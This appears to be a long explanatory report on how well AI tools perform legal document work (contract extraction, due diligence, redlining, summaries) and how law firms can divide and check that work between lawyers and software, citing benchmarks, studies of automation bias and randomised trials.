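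Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), from 19 November, has the newest results on this wider set of legal tasks. The leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but fully passed only 27.1% of the tasks. The average task in Harvey's public set has about 60 criteria, so a typical output fails about two. Those two might concern only formatting, or something as important as the warehouse lease. A lawyer has to read the memo to find out, and may also have to read the contracts if the memo leaves something out.

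Other current models scored lower, with GPT-6.2 Astra passing 16% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 passing 5%. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led in May with about 7%. Some of the rise since then may come from repairs to the test. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Because an agent must meet every criterion to pass a task, each of these could have made a whole task impossible.

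Reviewing a full data room is a much harder test. In Harvey's *Post-Training RLM Agents for End-to-End M&A Diligence*, published after July 2026, agents had to write complete due diligence memos for 50 invented companies, with up to 5,000 documents in a data room. The marking schemes had hundreds of criteria. With a standard set-up, the models met 23.3% of the criteria on average, and none met every criterion for any company.

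The main reason seems to be that the agents hardly read anything. They searched for likely documents and stopped early, and no run covered more than 1% of the data room. Harvey then had a lead agent divide the reading among other agents, much as a law firm divides work among specialists. Most runs then covered nearly the whole room, and the average rose to 62.4%. Claude Opus 5 gained 35 points, and its cost per data room fell from about $18 to $7.

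A firm that buys a contract review tool should ask for a log of the documents the tool opened. Without one, a memo that reports no problems with 600 leases could come from a tool that read only six. Letting the agents that read documents delegate to further agents doesn't always help. When Harvey tried this, the average score on 14 data rooms fell by 19 points.

The 62.4% is hard to compare with human work because no lawyers took the test. Harvey, which sells due diligence software, invented the companies and ran the test, and a language model marked the memos. Real data rooms may be less orderly than the test's. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, which all now have successors, so current scores could well be higher.

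### Marking up a draft against a playbook

The chain's playbook for new leases might contain these positions on change of control:

| The landlord's draft | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Consent required, "not to be unreasonably withheld" | Accept |
| Consent required, with no limit on refusing it | Negotiate: add those words |
| Landlord may end the lease after any change of control | Reject |
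| Landlord gets a say in the sale of the holding company | Escalate to a senior lawyer |

The original clause falls in the second row, and the reviewer can fix it by adding five words. But if the landlord's draft defines a change of control to include the sale of a parent company, the reviewer should escalate the clause, even though its wording is identical. Software that checks only the clause against the playbook will then make the wrong change, and the edit will look reasonable.

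Later rounds of negotiation require more reading. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task in which an agent receives a services agreement that both sides have already edited, along with earlier drafts, the playbook, and emails recording what each side has conceded. The agent has to accept, negotiate, reject or escalate each new change, then produce a marked-up draft for the other side and a separate list of open issues for its own side. Keeping the two separate is important because a comment such as "we can go up to two years" in the marked-up draft would reveal the client's position. Harvey announced 500 contracting tasks in June 2026 but gave no scores with them.

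In the Vals AI report of 2025, redlining was one of two tasks on which the lawyers clearly beat the software. Harvey Assistant's score is 65.0% in the report's table but 59.4% in its text. The lower figure is probably right, because the test had 69 checks and passing 41 of them gives 59.4%, while no whole number of passes gives 65.0%. By the same calculation, the lawyers would have passed 55 checks and the other product, Vincent AI, 37.

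The products did much better when a question contained the clauses as plain text than when they had to read a formatted document with tracked changes. Vals AI tested the products' general assistants, not their dedicated redlining features. The test had only 20 questions, most about changing a single clause in a specified way, so it is fairly weak evidence of how well the products would handle a full playbook review.

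The newest detailed test of contract markup is RedlineBench, which the company Crosby built with micro1 and released in June 2026. Lawyers acted out three negotiations between a small software company and large customers, with four rounds of edits in each. They listed the most important decisions in each round, and a panel of three language models graded the AI systems against those criteria. Each system had the playbook for the side it represented.

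| Model | Overall | First round | Average length of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 510 characters |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 318 characters |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 518 characters |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 464 characters |
| Lawyers | no score given | no score given | 101 characters |

The models did worst in the first round, when they had a clean draft and had to decide what to change. Differences of taste probably don't explain this, because that was also the round in which the lawyers agreed most about what mattered. This weakness is a problem for firms because a playbook review usually starts with the other side's standard contract.

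The models also accepted too many of the other side's edits. They accepted 80–99% of the edits the lawyers thought were acceptable, but rejected only 6–50% of those the lawyers thought should be rejected. All four models scored above 80% on moving the deal towards signature, but these scores are misleading because a program that accepted every edit would also do well.

Replacing a whole paragraph to add five words makes the other side reread it and may reopen points that both sides had settled. The models usually made one large change in each paragraph they edited, while the lawyers made several small ones.

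Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) reports that human lawyers were still better. That is probably true, but another competent lawyer would also have missed some of the criteria, because each set came from particular lawyers' views of the deal. GPT-5.5's score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that it was half as good as a lawyer.

BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* describes a small test by the contract software company Ivo. A lawyer who reviewed 19 contracts scored 4.56 out of 10, Ivo's product scored 4.52, and the general-purpose Claude for Word scored 3.50. With so few reviews, the first two scores are effectively a tie, but the lawyer took about 10 hours in total, while Ivo's product took less than three minutes per contract. LegalOn's *2026 Contract Review Benchmark* also concludes that general-purpose AI gets the most important provisions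 wrong. Ivo and LegalOn both sell specialised alternatives, so a firm should repeat the comparison on its own contracts before paying extra for one.

All four models in RedlineBench now have successors, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores are out of date. Harvey also reports that a model it trained for legal work did substantially better on RedlineBench than the model it started from. A firm can test whether a current tool accepts too many changes by giving it a draft in which all 20 of the other side's changes break the playbook. If the tool accepts eight of them, the firm's lawyers need to read every change it accepts.

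### Which job has the best evidence?

Extracting terms from contracts is clearly the task with the best evidence. Several groups have tested software on real contracts using lawyers' answers as the reference, and some have compared it directly with lawyers. Extraction is also the easiest task for a firm to test itself, because the questions have definite answers. But most of the evidence covers finding terms within a single contract. There is much less on amendments, and on whether a model can be trusted when it finds no clause.

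The largest tests are of due diligence, but the biggest one uses invented companies and has no human scores. A firm can use those results to choose how to set up its agents, but not to decide how many lawyers it can do without. Some tests of markup include comparisons with lawyers, but these are small or old, and competent lawyers can disagree about the right edit. In the markup tests, models tended to accept changes they should have rejected. This finding deserves the most weight of those on markup because all four models showed the tendency and a firm can easily check whether its own tool does too.

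## From review results to legal advice

The buyer of the shop chain wants to know whether it can complete the purchase without losing any shops, and what to do about landlords who might object. Someone therefore has to turn the 600 rows of extracted clauses into a report or a letter of advice. Most of the tests used to check the rows don't work on this document.

### Labels and interpretation

If two lawyers disagree about whether a lease contains a consent clause, one of them has usually made a mistake. But their one-page summaries of the lease can differ a great deal and both be good. One lawyer might start with the consent clause because the client is buying the company, while the other spends half the page on repairs because the roof leaks.

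Gaps are also harder to see in written advice than in a spreadsheet. An empty cell shows that nobody has answered the question for that lease, but a well-written page looks finished even if it never mentions the landlord's right to end the lease.

Cameron argues that statistical validation applies to yes-or-no labels but not to interpretive work. The Redgrave study of opioid documents tested no summaries, chronologies or case narratives, and the validation framework it used excludes them. Cameron sees no clear way to run a similar study on a chronology, because there are no yes-or-no answers to check it against. But the licence that covers the labelling also includes tools for summarising and building narratives, and lawyers already rely on their output in live cases.

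One part of the Redgrave study did involve interpretation. When the expert saw the tool's reasoning on 151 close calls, he changed ten to responsive and six to borderline. Cameron points out that the reasoning may have corrected him or merely persuaded him. No second expert checked the changes, and nobody tested whether the tool's reasoning could also have led him to reject documents he had marked responsive. The study therefore measures the quality of the labels but not of the reasoning behind them, which matters because a letter of advice consists largely of reasons.

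### Can free text be scored?

Several groups have scored free text by breaking it into separate points, so Cameron's claim about the answer key is too strong. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the legal software company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services. The researchers asked four lawyers how they check a colleague's work and found that lawyers tend to split an answer into individual statements and check each one. In LeMAJ, a language model does the same, tagging each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, then adding any important points the answer left out, tagged as missing.

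In one example, the question was about the payment terms in a services contract. The answer made three points: payment depends on a schedule, invoices are due within 45 days, and an order form may set different terms. LeMAJ tagged the first two as correct and the third as irrelevant. It added a missing point, that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late.

- Correctness = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect) = 2 ÷ 2 = 100%
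- Precision = correct ÷ (correct + irrelevant) = 2 ÷ 3 = 67%
- Recall = correct ÷ (correct + missing) = 2 ÷ 3 = 67%

The arithmetic is simple, but the tags are debatable. An order form that can override the 45 days seems quite relevant to a customer paying the invoice.

Splitting an answer into separate points, as LeMAJ does, helps lawyers agree on whether it is true, but not on what it should contain. When two lawyers scored 150 answers on a five-point scale, they agreed on correctness 77% of the time, and 88% when they used LeMAJ's separate points. Agreement on relevance, which includes whether the answer left anything out, rose only from 53% to 54%. LeMAJ's own relevance scores had a correlation of only about 0.36 with the lawyers' scores, though this was higher than for the other automated methods in the study.

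An overall score can also hide a serious failure. In a set of 2,144 points, lawyers had tagged 24 as incorrect. After training on the task, one small model scored 82% for agreement with the lawyers' tags but tagged no points as incorrect, so a firm using it to catch false statements would have caught none.

Parts of a chronology have right answers too. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Chinese civil cases. The better models put four events in the right order about 98% of the time, and were about as good at counting the days between two events. They scored 85–89% when they had to find the event nearest to a given one or every event within a period. These questions came from court judgments, in which a judge had already picked out the events that mattered, whereas a lawyer building a chronology from 50,000 emails has to pick them out first.

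Vals AI also had an answer key for summaries and chronologies, a list of pass-or-fail checks drawn from law firms' model answers. So answer keys are possible, but each one reflects somebody's view of what belongs in the document. Making one for a single piece of work also takes a lot of effort, because listing everything a letter of advice should contain is much of the work of writing it.

Cameron's boundary therefore depends partly on repetition. If a firm needs 600 lease summaries in the same format, it can write answer keys for a random 50 and estimate how often the rest omit a break right. It can't estimate an error rate this way for a single letter advising the client whether to go ahead.

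### What summaries leave out

Recent tests suggest that language models omit important facts much more often than they invent them. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 American civil rights cases, with files of very roughly 25,000 to 400,000 words. They compared the models' summaries with those of legal experts on 26 kinds of information, such as the filing date, the judge and any settlement terms.

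The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 55.3% and a precision of 66.6%. True details that the expert had left out also lowered precision, so less than a third of the content in its summaries may have been invented. Ten of the 12 models had a precision at least 10 percentage points above their recall.

The omissions were worst for settlement terms, which a client would probably care about most. Gemini almost always got the filing date right, but its account of the settlement terms was missing or incomplete in every case where the expert had included them. That was only eight of the 100 cases, a small sample. Settlements usually appear once, near the end of a long file, while the parties' names appear throughout. The shorter length of the models' summaries also contributed to the omissions. On the longest files, the experts wrote about 1,200 words and most of the commercial models wrote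 only 500 to 800, so a firm could recover some of the missing facts by asking for a longer summary.

Dou and colleagues also had models read the files in sections and keep a running list of facts. Recall was 28 points higher on average than in the top five models' summaries, but wrong entries tended to stay on the list. All the leading models in the test now have successors, which may well omit less.

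The imbalance was similar in the LeMAJ study, where lawyers tagged 857 points as missing and 24 as incorrect. By LeMAJ's formulas, the answers they reviewed were 97% correct and had a recall of 51%.

Invented content can still do more damage when it occurs. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) describes a Korean case in which the Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the mental capacity to agree to it, and sent the case back to the lower court. A language model accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court upheld the lower court's reasoning. The false details resembled real arguments about capacity, so a reader who didn't know the case would have little reason to doubt them.

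A second model asked to check the summary for gaps may miss them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested checking models on 500 pairs of medical notes, in which one note was sound and the other had a single known error. The models gave the flawed note a lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question or taking a vote among several answers didn't solve the problem.

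Listing the facts in the original conversation and checking the note for each one worked better, but still not well. The method's two versions caught 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarm rates of about 3% and 6%. Legal documents may give different results, but the explanation that Fox and colleagues propose should apply to them too. A model asked "Is anything missing?" has no text to examine, unlike one asked a specific question such as "Does the summary give the correct date of the break?"

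*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a similar checklist for depositions, which are transcripts of witnesses' pre-trial testimony. The prototype lists the facts in the transcript with page and line numbers, then marks each as present, partly present or missing in the summary. The paper doesn't report a test with lawyers. A model also compiles the list, so if it overlooks a fact, the prototype won't flag that fact as missing from the summary.

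A lawyer can reduce this risk by writing the list before seeing the summary. For a shop lease, it might include the rent, the end date, break rights, repairs and consent to a change of owner. Each item then becomes a yes-or-no question that the firm can test like any other label. The list won't cover unexpected terms, such as a landlord's option to buy the tenant's stock, so someone still has to read the important leases in full.

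### When a genuine citation supports the wrong advice

Citations help a lawyer check a summary, but Cameron reports Maura Grossman's warning that a citation shows only that the tool looked at the right document, not that it understood it. In an example from Farzi and colleagues, a summary says that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million, but the cited passage mentions only the $10 million and not life insurance. A lawyer who checks the citation in a hurry may see the matching number and miss the error.

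A public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. In the lawyer's experience, such a tool may give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a real case that doesn't say what the answer claims.

Even an accurate quotation can lead to wrong advice. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. One federal rule gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but the next paragraph gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. An answer of "yes, 30 days" would cite a real rule on the right subject and still be wrong. This mistake would only make the client hurry, but a client told 60 days when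 the limit was 30 could lose the right to appeal.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose checking whether a source exists, supports the statement, applies to the facts and jurisdiction, is current, and has the legal force the answer gives it. Their pilot used 18 answers that they wrote themselves, so it shows how these failures can happen but not how often they do. The checks are still useful for contracts. In the shop lease with the later amendment, for example, a report could quote the original definition of a change of control correctly and still be wrong about consent. Software that only searches the lease for the quoted words would not catch this error.

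Checking every sentence this thoroughly would take too long. Taranukhin and Shwartz limit the checks to consequential claims, those that would plausibly change what the client does if they turned out to be false. In a due diligence report, these claims include "no consent needed" but probably not the history of the shopping centre.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose the client is buying a company with 400 contracts, of which 30 require the other party's consent to the sale. The review has a 95% chance of finding each of these clauses, which is higher than the models' average in Onit's extraction test. On average, it will miss 1.5 of them (30 × 0.05). The chance of finding all 30 is 0.95^30, or 21%, so there is a 79% chance that the advice omits at least one. To have a 90% chance of finding all 30, the review would need a recall of about 99.6%.

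A second reader with the same recall could help a great deal. If the two readers' mistakes were fully independent, both would miss a given clause only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and the chance of missing at least one of the 30 would fall to about 7%. But the second reader would then have to find the clauses the first one missed as often as the rest, which is unlikely because some clauses are hard for everyone. One might be on a blurred scan, and another might let a supplier leave if it "does not approve of" the new owner, without using the word "consent".

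| Share of the first reader's misses that the second reader finds | Average number both miss | Chance that both miss at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (fully independent) | 0.08 | 7% |
| 80% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 53% |
| None | 1.5 | 79% |

If the second reader finds only half of what the first one missed, the client is still more likely than not to get an incomplete list. The incomplete lists of warranty disclaimers in the Vals AI test suggest that different products can miss the same items, and running the same model twice is probably even less useful than using two products.

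The second reader should therefore work differently from the first. A keyword search for "control", "consent" and "approve" takes almost no effort and would catch the supplier's clause, but it can't find anything on pages the software couldn't read, so a person has to look at those.

### Stating the limits in the advice

If the review finds 28 of the 30 clauses, the simplest thing to write is "28 contracts require consent". The client will reasonably conclude that the other 372 don't, which the firm doesn't know. A better version says what the firm read, how it read it, and what it may have missed:

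> On 1 December the data room held 412 contracts. We could not open 12 of them, which we list in the schedule. Software searched the other 400 for terms requiring consent to the sale, and our lawyers read every contract it flagged. We found 28 that require consent. Our lawyers also read a random 100 of the remaining 372 in full and found no others. We may still have missed some, and we have not seen any amendments that the seller kept outside the data room. We recommend asking the seller to promise in the purchase agreement that no other contract requires consent.

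The sentence about the random sample shouldn't reassure the client too much. With two missed clauses among the 372 contracts, a random sample of 100 would include neither of them 53% of the time. The firm should also be careful with phrases like "our review is 95% accurate", because the client may not realise that the other 5% could include its most valuable contract.

The report should also state the limits of individual findings. Lawyers who use LEXI, the German due diligence system, can base their wording on the labels it gives to extracted answers. "Not found" should become "we found no consent clause in the documents we read", and an inferred answer should be accompanied by an explanation of the inference.

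Blank sections also need an explanation. Hübers and colleagues designed LEXI to leave a topic blank in the draft report if the findings that lawyers have reviewed contain nothing relevant to it. This stops the model from guessing, but a client who sees nothing under "Insurance" may assume that the insurance is in order when the policy was in a locked file. LEXI labels unreadable and locked files separately so that the firm can list them. The report template also has room to describe the review's sources and scope.

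Such wording lets the client decide how much more review to pay for, whatever its effect on the firm's liability. At 40 minutes each, reading the 272 contracts that no lawyer has opened would take about 181 hours. The client can pay for all of that work, pay for a review of only the most valuable contracts, or rely on the seller's promise.

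## Dividing the work between lawyers and software

In the review described in the letter to the buyer, software searched all 400 contracts, and lawyers read the ones it flagged plus a random 100 of the rest. The firm could have divided the work differently. The choice of who reads first and who makes the final decision affects what a review costs and which mistakes reach the client.

### Four ways to divide the reading

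Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 are responsive. The software flags 2,000 documents, including 900 of the responsive ones. It marks 1,300 of the 2,000 as doubtful, and 300 of those are responsive. Lawyers read one document a minute. They wrongly reject one in five of the responsive documents they read, but they never accept a non-responsive one. For simplicity, assume that their mistakes are independent of the software's.

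| Arrangement | Documents lawyers read | Lawyer hours | Responsive documents found | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers read everything, no software | 10,000 | 167 | 800 | 0 |
| Software ranks, lawyers decide on the top 2,000 | 2,000 | 33 | 720 | 0 |
| Software decides, lawyers sample 500 | 500 | 8 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Lawyers read everything, software reads second | 11,280 | 188 | 944 | 0 |
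| Software decides, lawyers read the doubtful items | 1,300 | 22 | 840 | 100 |

When **software ranks documents and lawyers decide**, the firm avoids most of the reading, and the lawyers remove the false alarms. But the firm loses some responsive documents because the software ranks them too low, and others because a lawyer rejects them. The arrangement suits documents that somebody has to read anyway before they leave the firm. In *AI and the evolution of document review and production*, the Australian law firm MinterEllison expects lawyers using active learning to read every document they will produce, its attachments, and samples of the non-responsive documents.

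Active learning adds another risk, because the software learns from the lawyers' mistakes. Cameron uses this to explain why the contract lawyers' quality check in the Redgrave study missed their low recall. When a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, it was left out of the production and fed back to the software as an example of what to ignore, and the check couldn't detect this.

The firm saves the most time when **software decides and lawyers check a sample** of its answers. Sampling is a good way to catch a mistake the software repeats, such as a misread definition, but it will probably miss an isolated one, such as a wrong answer about a single lease. The arrangement works best for large sets of documents in which no single document matters much and false alarms do little harm, such as a first sort of the documents an opponent has handed over.

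When **software reads second**, the lawyers read everything first, then reread the documents they rejected but the software flagged. In the example there are 1,280 of these, including 180 responsive ones, and the lawyers accept four-fifths of the 180 on rereading. That figure is optimistic, because a lawyer who misread a document once may misread it again. The firm saves nothing on the first reading, though it may be able to drop a second human review. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what short texts reveal about their speakers, used this order and found that the model caught some human oversights. For example, the annotators had missed that someone who complains "This doesn't look vegetarian!" is probably a vegetarian. The extra reading may be worth paying for on a firm's most valuable contracts.

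**Software can flag uncertain documents for lawyers**, who then read only those. The review platform Everlaw grades each document yes, soft yes, soft no or no, and a lawyer quoted in its marketing case study, *Am Law 100 Firm Slashed Doc Review Time*, says the team could tell from the grades which sets to read first. This division of work is a good default for extraction and playbook checks, provided the software flags the documents it is likely to get wrong.

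Lawyers who review only the documents the software is unsure about will often miss its confident errors. In the Florida study, lawyers who read only the 368 borderline documents would have left 85 false alarms and 21 missed documents uncorrected. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three chatbots on 60 Indian contract law cases and found a pronounced pattern of high-confidence errors. Those models have since been replaced, but a firm that divides the work this way should still check a sample of the confident answers.

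A firm can mix these arrangements within one job. For the 600 leases, lawyers could read the 20 most valuable, then have the software read them too. The software could answer the questions about the other 580 and pass the doubtful ones to the lawyers, who would also check a sample of the rest.

### What stays with a lawyer

In every arrangement, a lawyer who knows the case has to set the criteria. Software can apply a definition of "responsive" to a million emails, but the lawyer has to write that definition and change it if the facts turn out differently. This is still true with active learning. MinterEllison says senior reviewers who know the issues should make the training decisions, because inconsistent decisions leave more documents with middling scores. The lawyer also has to decide which mistakes the client can accept, since this determines the cut-off score.

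Close calls stay with a lawyer because they may have no right answer for better software to find. If two experienced lawyers would disagree about whether an email shows "reckless disregard", somebody has to choose a reading and be ready to defend it to a judge. Advice stays with a lawyer too, because it depends on things that aren't in the documents, such as how badly the client wants the deal. The lawyer also has a professional duty to supervise the work.

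### Does a human check catch the software's mistakes?

Firms often reassure clients that a lawyer checks everything the software does. The value of this reassurance depends on how often the lawyer accepts the software's right answers and how often the lawyer catches its wrong ones. *From Process to Evidence* takes these two rates from research on how people use machines.

If the software gets 60 of the 600 leases wrong, a lawyer who catches 90% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct answers leaves about 11 leases wrong. A lawyer who catches only 30% of the errors, and wrongly changes the same 1%, leaves about 47. In both cases, the firm can truthfully tell the client that a lawyer checked every lease.

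The main reason to expect a low catch rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with less scrutiny than it needs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

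People also seem to defer to software more when disagreeing is inconvenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports the experiment closest to document review, in which 410 online workers labelled short texts with or without a language model's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, felt more confident, and moved strongly towards the model's labels. When the model was scored against these workers' answers, its F1 score for some labels rose by as much as 0.56. A firm that measures its software against decisions lawyers made after seeing the software's answers will get similarly inflated scores.

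There is respectable evidence, however, that experts are less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found this bias in nine studies but not in four others. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks resembling their real work, and most of the strong results came from studies of online workers with no stake in the answer. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores for defendants. It finds no sign that judges rely on the scores too much and reports that, if anything, the scores' influence declined over time.

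The mammogram result suggests that expertise alone doesn't solve the problem. Judges also had a reason to doubt the scores, because they were assessing a person in front of them and the score was a statistical prediction. A document reviewer may not have that reason. A partner reading a key contract is probably more like the judges, while a contract lawyer approving the 3,000th email of the week may be closer to the online workers. A firm can't tell from job titles which kind of reviewer it has, so it needs to measure how often its reviewers catch the software's errors.

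### The expert who changed his mind

The Redgrave follow-up is the most relevant test of how a lawyer reacts to the software's reasons. The expert saw those reasons for 151 documents that the software had flagged but he had marked not responsive. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline, and left the other 135 unchanged.

Keeling sees this as a success for software as a "second lens" and points out that the expert mostly stood by his own decisions. If he is right, the tool found one more responsive document for every 15 the expert reread, which is little work for an important case, and the expert's blind reading had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. Cameron suspects automation bias, since polished reasons with citations might lead a tired reader to defer to the software.

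The study can't show which of them is right. The expert could change his answers on the 151 documents only by moving towards the tool's. Sound reasons would change some of his answers, but so would reasons that were merely persuasive. He might also have changed some without being given any reasons, because people contradict themselves when they reread documents. The 135 unchanged answers are ambiguous too, since he may have rejected 135 bad arguments or stuck to some of his own mistakes.

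Cameron proposes having the tool also argue against documents that the first expert accepted, and having a second, independent expert decide the right answers without seeing the tool's reasons. It would help to have the first expert reread an additional group of documents without any reasons, and another group for which the researchers have told the tool to argue for the wrong answer. If bad arguments changed the first expert's mind about as often as good ones, the tool would be persuading him rather than correcting him.

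### What the randomised trials found

Three trials with law students give a better idea of when lawyers and software work well together. All three assigned access to AI at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from who chose to use it.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave 127 students six assignments, such as analysing a complaint and drafting a confidentiality agreement. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that quality rose on four of the six assignments, by about 10–28% with o1-preview and 8–15% with Vincent. Students also finished five of the six faster, by 12–28% with o1-preview and 14–37% with Vincent.

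The gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, with a clear improvement only when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document they had been given. AI did not improve the confidentiality agreement, the only transactional task. Work done with o1-preview also contained 11 invented facts or citations, against three with Vincent. Both tools date from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But AI improved the work's presentation more reliably than its accuracy, which is awkward for anyone relying on a person to check it.

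The second trial, which four Minnesota law professors published in April 2026, varied when students used AI. About 100 students worked through four connected tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law. When they were allowed AI, they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Task | Time limit | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Half the students | AI users did 50–70% better, and faster |
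| Answer six questions from memory | 10 minutes | Nobody | Earlier AI users did no worse |
| Apply the rule to a client's problem | 60 minutes | Nobody | Earlier AI users did better |
| Revise that memo | 20 minutes | Everybody | Weak memos often improved, strong ones sometimes got worse |

The professors had predicted that students who used AI at the start would do worse once they lost it, but they did better. Daniel Schwarcz, who worked on both trials, says on the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that AI had helped the students understand the rule. Another explanation, from Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, is that the AI users had better notes, since students could consult their earlier summaries while applying the rule. The test from memory is a cleaner measure of understanding, and it shows only that AI did no harm.

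The decline in strong memos is also less certain than it sounds. A memo that scores unusually well partly by luck will tend to score lower when marked again, and no group revised without AI for comparison. It is still plausible, as Schwarcz guesses, that tired students with 20 minutes left let the AI blur wording they had chosen carefully.

The Stanford trial is the closest of the three to legal review. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the court must check the creditor's papers itself. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then had each review 12 cases against seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the students saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file.

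The software first chose quotations, then searched the file for them and discarded any it couldn't find. It wrote its recommendation from those that remained. Students who had this help were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They made 62% fewer errors when checking whether sworn evidence supported the amount owed, which meant searching many pages. They made only 5% fewer errors when checking whether the creditor had asked for more than it originally claimed, which meant comparing two documents.

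Students with the software were also slightly more accurate than the software alone on six of the seven requirements, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They caught most of the software's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone avoided, so there was automation bias, but the benefit of the software's help outweighed it.

The trial can show little about the worst errors, because only 11 of the reviews compared involved a defect that should have made the case fail. Students without AI caught eight of them and students with AI caught nine. The participants were also new to the work, and a court lawyer with months of practice might gain less from AI. But real court staff have about four minutes per case, so they may need the help more.

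Quotations probably mattered a good deal. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared AI highlighting with AI summaries of legal complaints. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting cut the time the 206 law students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A careful reader of a summary still has to find the passage in the original text, which a highlight already marks.

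### Working rules for the lawyers who check

The simplest protection is for the lawyer to decide before seeing the software's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. Doing it for every document would cancel the time saved, but a firm can do it for a random sample. Hiding the answer on 58 of the 580 ordinary leases, at 40 minutes each instead of 8, would take about 31 extra hours. Suppose a lawyer agrees with the software on 98% of the leases when the answer is visible and 88% when it isn't. Either seeing the answer helps the lawyer avoid mistakes or the lawyer has stopped checking. A second lawyer can find out which by rereading the leases where the first lawyer and the software disagreed.

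The firm can also measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors. For example, it could change 40 correct answers to wrong ones, keep a private list of the changes, and mix the altered answers in with the others the lawyer checks. If the lawyer catches 30 of the 40, the catch rate is about 75%. If the lawyer also finds 15 real errors, there were probably about 20 real errors in total, so about five remain.

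The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, so some should be omissions, such as an answer reporting no consent clause in a lease that has one. A lawyer who only looks up quoted passages will miss all of these, and the firm needs to know if that is happening. Someone must also restore all 40 original answers before anyone relies on the results.

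The software's reasons for an answer help only when they make checking it easier than doing the task again, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews. Otherwise they can make people trust wrong answers more. A page number and a highlighted sentence therefore help a checker more than three paragraphs of argument. Correcting an answer should also take no more clicks than accepting it, because having to fill in a form to disagree encourages reviewers to agree.

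The Minnesota professors also advise against using AI under artificially tight deadlines or when mentally tired. They have little evidence for this, but the advice is sensible, though hard for law firms to follow. A firm can at least track how long reviews take. If a lawyer who normally takes eight minutes to check a lease is approving one every 90 seconds by late evening, someone should recheck that evening's work.

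### How junior lawyers learn

First-level review is dull, but some juniors have learned from it what an incriminating email looks like and when to ask for help. If software takes it over, new juniors may start their careers by checking work they have never done themselves.

The loss is easy to exaggerate, because contract lawyers were probably doing most of this work before language models arrived. Reading thousands of documents doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The contract lawyers in the Redgrave study had plenty of practice on the case but still rejected a third of the documents the expert considered responsive. Juniors probably learn more from hearing why they were wrong than from reading a large number of documents.

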